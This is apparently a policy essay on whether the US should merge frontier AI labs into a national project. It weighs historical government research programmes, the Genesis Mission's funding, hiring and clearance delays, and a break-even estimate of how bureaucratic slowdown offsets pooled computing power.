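Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry chose logic programming for the Fifth Generation project. In this approach, a programmer gives the computer facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) says the project employed around 100 young engineers. When it ended, the government offered the software free to anyone. A June 1992 New York Times report, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*,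 said that the project's path had seemed wise in 1982 but had turned out to be at odds with the computer industry's direction, and that its tenacity, usually considered a Japanese strength, had become a liability.

Bureaucracy doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) found the working environment at ICOT, the project's central institute, as good as those at IBM's research laboratory and the research institute SRI. He had worked at all three. He noted that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision and saw its uncompetitive hardware as the main failure. The project seems to have been well run, but it spent ten years on a technology that the rest of the world didn't adopt.

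The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who had believed in the approach, judged that the institute had met its technical goals but hadn't shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives (Shapiro, 1992). He partly blamed the way it developed applications in an artificial setting, away from people who needed them. Commercial labs are less likely to make that mistake, since customers soon stop paying for something they can't use.

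The project also had defenders. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised its large gains from parallel computing. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that it spread new knowledge among Japanese companies, although they doubted it was a good model for later projects. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the aim was basic research for the world's benefit, not industrial competitiveness. But Shapiro's own description of the goals from ten years earlier included systems suitable for the next decade's major computer applications, so the project's early supporters clearly hoped for practical use.

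Strategic Computing was partly an American response to the Japanese project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to develop chips, computers and AI software together so that they would combine into intelligent machines. One of its main bets was on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In the official plan, DARPA also promised an autonomous vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

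Roland and Shiman (2002) found in *Strategic Computing* that several parts of DARPA's programme worked well. By late 1989 a speech system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. The Navy got useful planning software, and the programme helped prove that computers with thousands of processors were practical. But researchers could not build a general expert system with all the abilities DARPA wanted, and the programme never integrated its parts.

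Paperwork was a nuisance there too. Roland and Shiman spent eight months settling the contract for their history, and they joke that DARPA had contracted out its bureaucracy to other institutions. But they think the programme failed for a more basic reason, which is that DARPA was trying to plan how to connect inventions that nobody had yet made. Its managers also wanted to support many lines of research in case some failed, and the more varied those lines were, the harder it was to fit their results together. The managers tried at least eight management schemes in ten years.

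The programme may also have come too early. *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of its goals were out of reach whatever DARPA did. John Alic, reviewing the history in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology), thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, because it combined so many kinds of research and some results might take decades to appear.

Neither programme invested much in neural networks, the technology behind today's frontier AI. Roland and Shiman write that Strategic Computing "discounted" them. A supporter of centralisation could fairly answer that private investors did no better, since in the 1980s they funded expert-system companies, many of which failed. Neural networks survived mainly in small university groups in several countries. Neither government had tried to control all AI research, so those groups could continue, and Japanese computer companies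 could keep selling ordinary machines. If either programme had been the only AI effort its country allowed, the same mistakes would have done much more damage.

### How different are today's labs?

The leading AI labs resemble one another more than the Human Genome Project resembled Celera. They all train very large neural networks on text and other data, mostly using some version of the transformer, and then improve the models by rewarding good answers. If that approach hit a limit, every leading lab would hit it at about the same time, so having several labs offers less protection than having several independent approaches would.

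The labs have still made different bets at important moments. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI was bolder about training ever larger versions to predict the next word, and released GPT-3 in 2020. A country whose only lab was Google might have waited longer for a model like that. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. Google had an experimental one by December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January and Anthropic in February.

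Supporters of centralisation could take those five months as evidence that the labs have much the same ideas and waste chips by repeating one another's work. Others could reply that if OpenAI's managers had rejected the idea, somebody else would probably have tried it within a year or so. Both arguments are plausible, and the labs' secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much their research differs.

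Bolder alternatives tend to come from smaller companies and universities. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he announced he was leaving to start a company to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not by itself stop such work. A law that banned training above some size outside the central project might stop it, because researchers often can't tell whether a new method is any good until they try it on a large model. They would then have to ask the project for chips, and its reviewers would mostly be people who had built their careers on the existing method.

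### Could rivals work inside one project?

A government could try to keep the benefits of competition by running rival teams within a single project. Davidson and Hadshar note that such teams might still race each other, and Scherer says that a company or government agency can pursue parallel routes just as a market does. But he warns that an organisation running several attempts may favour certain broad approaches, making the attempts similar and reducing the gain from having several.

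DARPA's Strategic Computing programme once ended up with two autonomous vehicles, almost by accident. Martin Marietta was building the official one and had to give regular public demonstrations, which left its engineers little time to try out unproven software. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, therefore backed a proposal from Carnegie Mellon University to combine the programme's vision software and test it on the university's own vehicle. Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the official vehicle, resisted because he thought there was only enough money for one, but he reluctantly gave way.

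In November 1987 the official vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a test road, and DARPA cancelled it the following April. Carnegie Mellon continued work on its own vehicle, and a successor that used neural networks later drove at up to about 100 kilometres an hour on a highway. If Kelly had won the argument for having one vehicle instead of two, DARPA would have kept only the official vehicle, which it later cancelled.

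America's nuclear weapons programme deliberately used rival teams. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, to compete with Los Alamos. Livermore's first two test explosions, in 1953, were embarrassingly weak, and an official looking to save money could have cited them as a reason to close it. But the laboratory had its own managers, staff and political supporters, and it went on to design a warhead small enough for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile.

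Japan's best-known success with rival teams inside one project came shortly before the Fifth Generation project. Between 1976 and 1980, five competing companies, including Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, worked together on the technology for making much denser chips. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, puts the cost at about $288 million, of which the government lent 43%. Around 100 researchers worked in a shared laboratory with six teams, each including people from more than one company. Three of the teams, each led by someone from a different company, worked on ways to draw finer circuits.

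The companies were openly hostile at first. They took about six months to agree where to put the laboratory and about a year to settle what it would study. The managing director, Masato Nebashi, spent much of the next four years drinking with the researchers and listening to their complaints. By 1980 the laboratory had built three kinds of machine that drew circuits with electron beams, and its technical head thought Japan had caught up with IBM.

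A centralised AI project would lack several of the conditions that helped the Japanese project. Everyone in that project knew what they were aiming at, because they expected IBM to launch computers with such chips by about 1980. The shared laboratory worked only on basic technology, and the companies went on competing to sell products. The researchers' own employers continued to judge their work, and all the researchers went back to their employers when the project ended. Researchers from a merged OpenAI and Anthropic would have no separate companies to return to, and within a few years they would probably think of themselves as colleagues under one director.

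That director would also have to keep giving chips to a team whose method he thought was wrong. Auditors would call that team's work duplication, and the favoured team could always say that it would finish sooner with the other team's chips. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the leaders of a single project can reverse its safeguards, which are a matter of policy, whereas separate companies have to compete. Congress could protect the second team by guaranteeing it a third of the chips by law. But if that team's method failed, the director would have to go back to Congress before using those chips for anything else.

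## How fast the US government funds, buys and hires for AI now

A law guaranteeing a research team a third of the chips would have no effect until someone had funded and bought the chips and hired the team. Unless Congress granted exemptions like those of 1941, a national AI project would have to do this under the US government's current budget, contracting and personnel rules. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up research with AI, has been working under these rules for a year.

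Genesis applies AI to science and does not train a rival to the labs' best models. Its research teams use models that industry partners supply, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Genesis is therefore a fair test of how quickly the government can provide funding and sign agreements, but not of how quickly it could do frontier AI research.

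### The first year of Genesis

President Trump launched Genesis by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to double American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

| Date | What happened | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Trump signs the order | |
| December 2025 | The department announces $320 million for shared computing and AI models for science | Under 6 weeks |
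| March 2026 | The department invites proposals for about $294 million | Nearly 4 months |
| 28 April 2026 | Applications close | 5 months |
| 22 July 2026 | The department selects 278 projects | 8 months |
| 8 October 2026 | The department announces 12 larger awards, worth $159 million | 10 months |
| 24 November 2026 | Genesis has 297 projects and no budget for 2027 | 12 months |

The December money, reported by FedScoop, came quickly, but teams that had to compete for funds waited much longer. The department first drew up a list of 26 scientific challenges, then opened a competition covering 21 areas, from manufacturing to nuclear physics (Inside Government Contracts, *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission*, 2026). This preparation took about 16 of the 34 weeks between the order and the first selections. Applicants then had six weeks to write proposals, and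 reviewers took 12 weeks to judge them.

Twelve weeks is quick for federal science. The competition drew more than 5,000 submissions, twice as many as any comparable one before it, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, aims to answer applicants within six months. But a place on the July list did not guarantee any money. The department still had to negotiate terms with each team, and it could drop a project at any point in the negotiations. The 12 larger awards followed in October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the total at 297 projects. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.)

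Operation Warp Speed had an authorised vaccine 30 weeks after its launch, while Genesis took 34 weeks to choose its first competitive projects. The difference probably comes more from urgency and money than from the Energy Department's competence, since Warp Speed was responding to a deadly pandemic and Genesis faced no comparable emergency.

An AI lab's head of research can give a team chips for a new idea the same week. A centralised project could do the same for its own researchers, because it would not hold a national competition for each experiment. Genesis is a better guide to how long the project would take to bring in outsiders, such as a university group with an unusual training method. If the project controlled all the large clusters, such a group might wait eight months to find out whether it could use one.

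The department may also have too few staff to run competitions and manage awards. Its science and energy innovation offices oversee more than 5,000 awards worth $41.1 billion, and their new funding activity fell steeply in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026). The federation suspects that understaffing caused the drop but has not established this.

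### Starting new work on last year's budget

The federal financial year begins on 1 October. Agencies usually start drafting their budgets about a year and a half earlier, and the president sends Congress a combined request in the months before the year begins. Committees in both chambers then write 12 spending bills, which the House and Senate have to pass in identical form. If a president thinks of a project in November, the earliest it can normally get its own funding is therefore the following October.

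Genesis began 12 days after the end of a 43-day government shutdown. The Energy Department was then running on a stopgap budget that lasted until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). Genesis had no appropriation of its own, so the department paid for it out of existing ones. Most of the money came from the regular science budget and from funds that the national laboratories can spend at their discretion, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The 2025 budget law also contained $150 million for civilian AI research in science and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

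Borrowing from existing budgets let Genesis start at once, but it made other scientists fear for their own funding. Darío Gil, who runs both Genesis and the department's science programmes, has disputed reports that he is diverting research money to it. A national AI project that started partway through a financial year would meet the same resistance on a much larger scale, because no science budget is big enough to absorb the cost of a frontier training run unnoticed.

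Congress seldom finishes its 12 annual spending bills by October, so it usually passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate for weeks or months. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists a ban on new projects among the standard terms. The July draft by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) bars agencies from using the money to start or resume anything that had no funding in fiscal 2026.

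A stopgap budget that holds spending at last year's rate hurts a fast-growing project more than a stable one. Suppose an AI project spent $1 billion last year and plans to spend $4 billion this year, at an even rate. During a five-month stopgap it can spend about $420 million instead of the nearly $1.7 billion it planned. It has to put off most of its new chip orders until March, so those chips arrive five months later than planned. The stopgap would barely affect a project that planned to spend the same amount as last year.

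Stopgap funding laws, called continuing resolutions, funded the government for 43% of the time from 2013 through 2027, according to the Peterson Foundation's *Continuing Resolutions Were Designed to Be Stopgap Measures*. In four years since 2007, including 2025, one lasted the whole year. Of 74 defence acquisition programmes GAO asked, 36 reported schedule changes caused by stopgaps, such as late contracts or deliveries, and roughly half reported no effect on their schedules. GAO cautions that the available data often don't allow it to measure the harm precisely.

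The stopgap funding law in force in early December 2026 was passed in an unusually orderly way. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed it four weeks before the financial year began, after large majorities in both chambers voted for it. It expires on 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expects another stopgap to follow and last until February or March, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. If Congress passes nothing, some agencies will run out of money for the third time in 2026.

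Congress can make exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies. Rounds thought the next stopgap might contain some, and the White House has asked for extra money for its Golden Dome missile defence system. A national AI project with enough support in Congress could probably get one too, but if it needed one every year, it would have to spend part of each autumn lobbying for it. Congress could also give the project money that lasts for several years, so that a late budget would matter less.

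A shutdown is worse than stopgap funding, and being important to national security only partly protects an agency from one. During the 2025 shutdown, the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons sent home about 1,400 of its own employees.

### The office that Congress would not fund

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, which would run Genesis. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows no funding for the office in earlier years. Both chambers rejected the request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The Senate's draft bill would instead allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work, spread across three existing offices. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released that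 draft on 12 November, six weeks into fiscal 2027.

The larger figure also covered supercomputers and some quantum computing, so the two are not directly comparable. Along with its request for the new office, the administration proposed cutting the department's main science office by 13%, to $7.1 billion. The two offices would together have received $8.3 billion. The House bill would give the science office alone $8.525 billion, including more for computing and Genesis, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee. The House was therefore willing to spend slightly more than the president had requested, but through existing offices.

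AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reported in June that a House committee had expressed support for Genesis but also asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure. The request is reasonable, but answering it takes staff time. Managers of a frontier AI project would find it much harder to answer, because they might not know in January how many chips they would need in December.

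Gil says that Genesis is "limited by funding" and that he has no higher priority than Congress. He has spent many months briefing members and giving them demonstrations. The heads of private labs also spend a lot of time raising money, but they can go to several investors, so one refusal doesn't leave them waiting a year. The whole $1.2 billion request was also small, at about 1% of what the Stargate venture planned to invest each year.

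In July, the White House announced $5 billion for Genesis, made up of commitments by more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). This does not fill the gap, because Gil does not control those agencies' budgets. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models.

### Supercomputers through partnerships

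Genesis has bought computers much faster than it has secured funding from Congress. The department brought Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, online in less than a year. Frontier, an earlier machine at the same laboratory, took three years from the contract announcement in 2019 to its first record-breaking run in 2022.

Lux came out of a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD that the department announced in October 2025. Reuters reported at the time that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The government therefore did not have to design a computer from scratch or wait for an appropriation to buy one. Lux also uses chips that AMD was already selling, whereas Frontier needed new ones.

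Lux is the best evidence from Genesis's first year that a federal agency can move at something near a company's pace. The plan in October 2025 was to have it running within six months. That schedule would not be remarkable for a private builder. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built the first part of its Colossus data centre, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

Partnerships delay the need for Congress's money more than they remove it. Part of the rejected $1.2 billion would have paid to run the new supercomputers and improve the buildings and power supplies around them. Partners also expect something in return, in this case a share of the machine. A national project that needed every chip for one training run could not offer that. If the project absorbed the labs, the government would also lose its most obvious partners.

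### Twelve years for a weapon

The Defense Department is the government's largest buyer of new technology. Its big programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a usable weapon system, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO expects the average to rise further because several programmes have delayed intermediate steps without changing their final dates.

This figure exaggerates the case that a government AI project would be slow. A new submarine or bomber needs a design, a factory and years of testing, while an AI project would mostly buy chips that Nvidia already makes and put them in buildings that contractors know how to construct.

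The department's fast route is a closer comparison. Since the 2010s it has let some programmes skip many of the usual steps if they aim to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes GAO examined entered this route with technology that was not ready. Of eight programmes on it now, seven still have technology that is not ready. Some earlier programmes ended without producing anything soldiers could use. GAO wants the department to develop new technologies separately and admit only proven ones to the fast route, and the department agreed.

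That advice would suit an AI project's data centres, but it would suit the search for better training methods much less well, because those methods are unproven by definition and a lab tests them on the same chips. Five years would also be a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was only four years old in December 2026.

Flexible contracts help with some purchases. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon used other transaction agreements, which Operation Warp Speed also relied on, to sign deals worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These deals were for the use of existing models, which is one of the easier things to buy. The Army used the same kind of agreement for an augmented-reality headset, but no contract could solve the headset's technical problems, and GAO reported in June 2026 that after three attempts over eight years it was still not ready for combat.

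The Pentagon is trying again to speed up its buying. Under a strategy it issued in November 2025, a single executive oversees each group of related programmes, has more freedom to move money between them, and must prefer commercial products. An April 2025 order directed officials to cut the government-wide purchasing rules to little more than what the law requires. These changes target the delays that James Q. Wilson described, and they go further than most earlier attempts, but nobody has yet shown that they shorten delivery times. GAO found in 2024 and again in 2025 that the department had struggled to carry out previous reforms with the same purpose. GAO also notes that the department has still not fully adopted many recommendations it accepted.

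### Hiring and pay

Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to fill a job in fiscal 2024. The target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days, according to the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM's) *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. For most posts, an agency has to advertise publicly and check each applicant against fixed standards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* explains. In May 2025, OPM told agencies to shorten applications and let specialists in the field assess candidates. OPM's *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* shows that it was still working out how to measure success in the first year of these changes, so there is no reliable figure for whether hiring has become faster.

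Taking a hundred days to hire someone is slow but not extreme, and pay is a much bigger obstacle. A senior researcher at a private company can easily take three months to start a new job, because they may have to give notice, wait for shares to vest or move house.

Most federal salaries cannot exceed about $197,000 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than seven times as much, and the best-known researchers get far more than the average. Some people would accept a pay cut for a few years out of patriotism or curiosity, as many scientists did at Los Alamos. Several thousand people seem less likely to do so, and a training run depends on its engineers as much as on a few famous scientists.

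Agencies have special hiring powers. After President Biden ordered a recruitment drive in October 2023, they hired about 250 AI specialists in a year, partly by using an exemption from the usual ranking of applicants. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which set out to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000. These schemes could help an ordinary agency use AI well, but they are too small to staff a frontier lab, since OpenAI alone has several thousand employees.

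The pay limit would matter much less if the government did not employ the researchers. The companies and universities that run the national laboratories set their own salaries. On many federal contracts, the government will reimburse no more than about $670,000 a year for one person's pay, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and a company can add more from its own funds. A merged company outside the civil service might not face even that limit. Pay is therefore a strong argument against a state agency for opponents of nationalisation such as Tyler Cowen, but a fairly weak one against a contractor-run project if Congress is willing to defend million-dollar salaries in public.

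### Clearances and citizenship

Security checks would be harder to avoid, because one of the main reasons for a national project is to keep AI secrets from China. A contractor's employee who needs a first top-secret clearance now waits 243 days on average, according to the latest official figures, reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126.

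Other official figures look much better, partly because they measure something else. The time taken by top-secret investigations fell from 157 days to 60, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. That figure leaves out the paperwork and the final decision, and it counts only the fastest 90% of cases. The improvement is probably real but may not last, because the number of unfinished investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 that summer. The data are also poor. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, an industry guide for employers, GAO found in December 2025 that 86% of the timeliness figures it checked were inaccurate.

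An eight-month wait for clearances need not hold up a project for the whole eight months. The council estimates that about 80% of the people the government vets can start work based on early checks, though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. Staff who already have a clearance can transfer within the Defense Department in about two days. A sensible government would also let the labs' researchers keep working while it investigated them, since they already know the secrets. The wait would affect new recruits most, along with anyone whom investigators could not clear quickly because of relatives or money abroad.

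Foreign citizens generally cannot get a security clearance. The government can give a few of them limited access to particular secrets, but nothing top secret. An agency can also hire them for ordinary civil service jobs only if it can find no qualified citizen.

This would exclude a good part of the workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, since many of those who studied abroad have become US citizens and some who studied in America are foreigners. But even if only a quarter of a lab's best researchers were foreign citizens, losing them would probably slow the lab more than any delay described in this section.

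The Manhattan Project made exceptions for foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first chain reaction, and the government had classed him as an enemy alien until seven weeks earlier. A national AI project could likewise clear people individually, or it could keep most of its research unclassified. But in June 2026 the administration barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which suggests it may be reluctant to make exceptions. Labs in other countries would be glad to hire their own nationals if the project turned them away.

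### When officials choose the chips

DeepSeek, in China, is an example of a lab whose purchases came under political pressure. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after the success of its R1 model that January. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Huawei chips, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and missed a launch planned for May. The newspaper's sources said slow preparation of the training data also caused some of the delay.

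DeepSeek was a private company, so a government can slow a lab down in this way without owning it. An American project would have no reason to avoid Nvidia, the leading American supplier, but Congress has imposed similar conditions elsewhere. For example, it required NASA to build its Moon rocket from space shuttle parts. DeepSeek switched back to Nvidia within months, whereas NASA would have had to ask Congress to change the law before it could drop the shuttle's engines.

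## How much delay would cancel the gain from pooled computing power?

Delays in funding, buying and hiring might not matter much if a national project began with a large enough advantage in computing power. Comparing the delays with the advantage requires a common unit. Researchers often use effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods turn it into capability. A lab can double its effective compute by running twice as many chips, or by finding a method that gets the same result with half as many.

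### What Apollo's budget would buy

Berg and Ho (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how large a model a national project could train in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, and the same share of GDP today would be about $122 billion a year. NASA cost 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, or about $244 billion. If the government spent the larger sum every year for three years, with four-fifths going to hardware, and then used all the project's chips for 100 days to train one model, the training would involve about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

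In another estimate, Berg and Ho projected how many chips American companies would buy from Nvidia anyway, and imagined the project taking over most of them. That gave it the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. This is roughly 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and about two years ahead of the trend.

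The two methods produce similar results because American companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on the hardware. An Apollo-sized budget therefore added little to that spending, and most of the project's advantage came from putting the chips under one management.

Electricity looks like a weaker part of the estimate. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho suggested that the government could requisition power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer allows requisitions. They also suggested using new gas plants due to open in 2027, but the chips would need 7.4 of the 8.8 gigawatts they counted nationwide.

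Private spending has since far exceeded Apollo's. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to 3% of US GDP. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested over $210 billion between July and September, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). At that rate, they spend as much as Apollo's $244 billion every 15 weeks, though not all of it goes on AI. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast of $957 billion for nine American and Chinese cloud companies in 2026.

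A narrower measure leads to the same conclusion. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The increase alone is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP and one and a half times NASA's.

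Adding $244 billion to nearly $1 trillion would raise spending by about a quarter, which is about a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Computing power would probably grow by less, because chips and memory are scarce and some of the money would only push up their prices. Government money could matter more if private money ran short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that five of the largest companies were about to start spending more on capital projects than their operations bring in. But if private investment levelled off at $1 trillion a year, Congress would have to provide another $1 trillion a year to double the total, about four times what Apollo's share of GDP would provide.

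### What a merger would add

The gain from centralising therefore depends mainly on how many chips the labs could combine. Epoch AI has tentatively estimated how many the five best-equipped labs were using at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta in this table are the parent companies' chip totals multiplied by Epoch's rough estimates of the share each lab used.

| Lab | H100 equivalents | Basis of the estimate |
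|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9 million | Slightly under half of Google's working chips |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | The power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Known data centres and a leaked rival estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta | About 1 million | Roughly half of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its Colossus data centres and some smaller sites |

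Together the five labs had a little over six million, between three and four times as many as the largest lab had alone. Merging only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have given about 2.4 times as many. In 2025, Berg and Ho thought pooling alone would give a project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing one and bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

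Epoch AI found that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Companies use much of the rest to recommend posts on Instagram, run openly available models or serve other businesses. Five American cloud companies hold around 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI, and a project that took their entire share would have at least six times as much as the largest lab. But the government would have to outbid or evict the companies' customers, and it has no clear legal power to evict them.

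A merged project could also stop serving customers and use the freed chips for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented but plausible breakdown in which a lab uses 64% of its chips to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Moving all of the 19% to research would give researchers about 30% more computing power. It would also end the revenue that pays for much of the computing, so the project would depend on Congress to replace that money.

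Some pooling already happens through the market. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If one lab held half of the five labs' chips, merging all five would only double that lab's computing power.

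Engineers would have to adapt much of the labs' software before they could use all the merged chips for one purpose. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, in data centres far apart. A tripling of computing power is therefore a fair central guess at what a merger would eventually provide, though it might take many months.

### A break-even example

Nobody has measured how much a merger would slow the labs, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose a merger triples the leading lab's computing power at once, which is 1.58 doublings. Suppose also that computing power otherwise grows 2.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms and data make it three times as effective each year. Effective compute then normally grows 7.5-fold a year, or 2.9 doublings. The gain from pooling therefore equals about six and a half months of normal progress.

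A project slowed 25% by bureaucracy loses 0.73 doublings a year compared with private labs. After about 2.2 years, it has lost the 1.58 doublings it gained from pooling computing power and is only as far along as private labs would have been. With a 50% slowdown, this happens after 1.1 years. In either case, the project then falls further behind every year.

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total in use has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually fall to the same rate.

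The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its higher estimate on how quickly the computing needed to match an earlier model falls. This measure may overstate progress at the frontier, since copying a known result is easier than getting it first.

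| Assumption changed from the example | Years to break even if 10% slower | If 25% slower | If 50% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| The merger only doubles the leader's computing power | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| The merger multiplies it by five | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Algorithms improve sixtyfold a year | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bureaucracy slows algorithms but not the growth of computing power | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

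The size of the slowdown matters most. Raising it from 10% to 50% makes the advantage run out five times as fast, while varying the merger's size or algorithmic progress across its plausible range changes how long the advantage lasts by a factor of two or three. The result also depends on which work the bureaucracy slows. The last row shows the case Qian and Xu's theory suggests, in which only the search for new methods slows down.

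Centralising makes more sense for someone who expects the decisive advances in AI very soon than for someone who expects them in ten years. Pooling is worth six and a half months, so with a 25% slowdown the project would still be about three and a half months ahead of private labs after its first year. That assumes the merger takes no time, but Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years for setting it up. If reorganisation halved the pace for just one year, it would use up more than 90% of the gain. The Genesis Mission took longer than six and a half months just to choose its first competitive projects.

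### More chips for experiments

The example probably understates the gain from pooling, because it treats the extra chips as a single head start. Researchers would also have three times as many chips for experiments, which could speed up the search for better methods. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) addresses a related question with a simple model in which research depends equally on people's work and on computing power for experiments. In that model, tripling the computing power while the staff stays the same would speed up the search by a factor of the square root of three, making it about 73% faster.

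This faster pace would not last, because researchers would use up the easier discoveries sooner. If it lasted a year, it would add 1.16 doublings to the original 1.58. The 25% slowdown would then take about 3.8 years to cancel the gain, up from 2.2.

The advantage of some methods also grows with computing power. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer with an older kind of model. At the smaller scale, the older model needed about six times as much computing power to match the transformer. At 30 times that scale, it needed 26 times as much. A bigger project might therefore get more out of methods everybody already knows. These experiments used tiny models, though, and the pattern may differ at the scale of a modern training run.

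Very large training runs also cause delays because developers first test a new scale with smaller trial runs, which take time however many chips they own. Berg and Ho suggest this testing is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected and required far more human effort.

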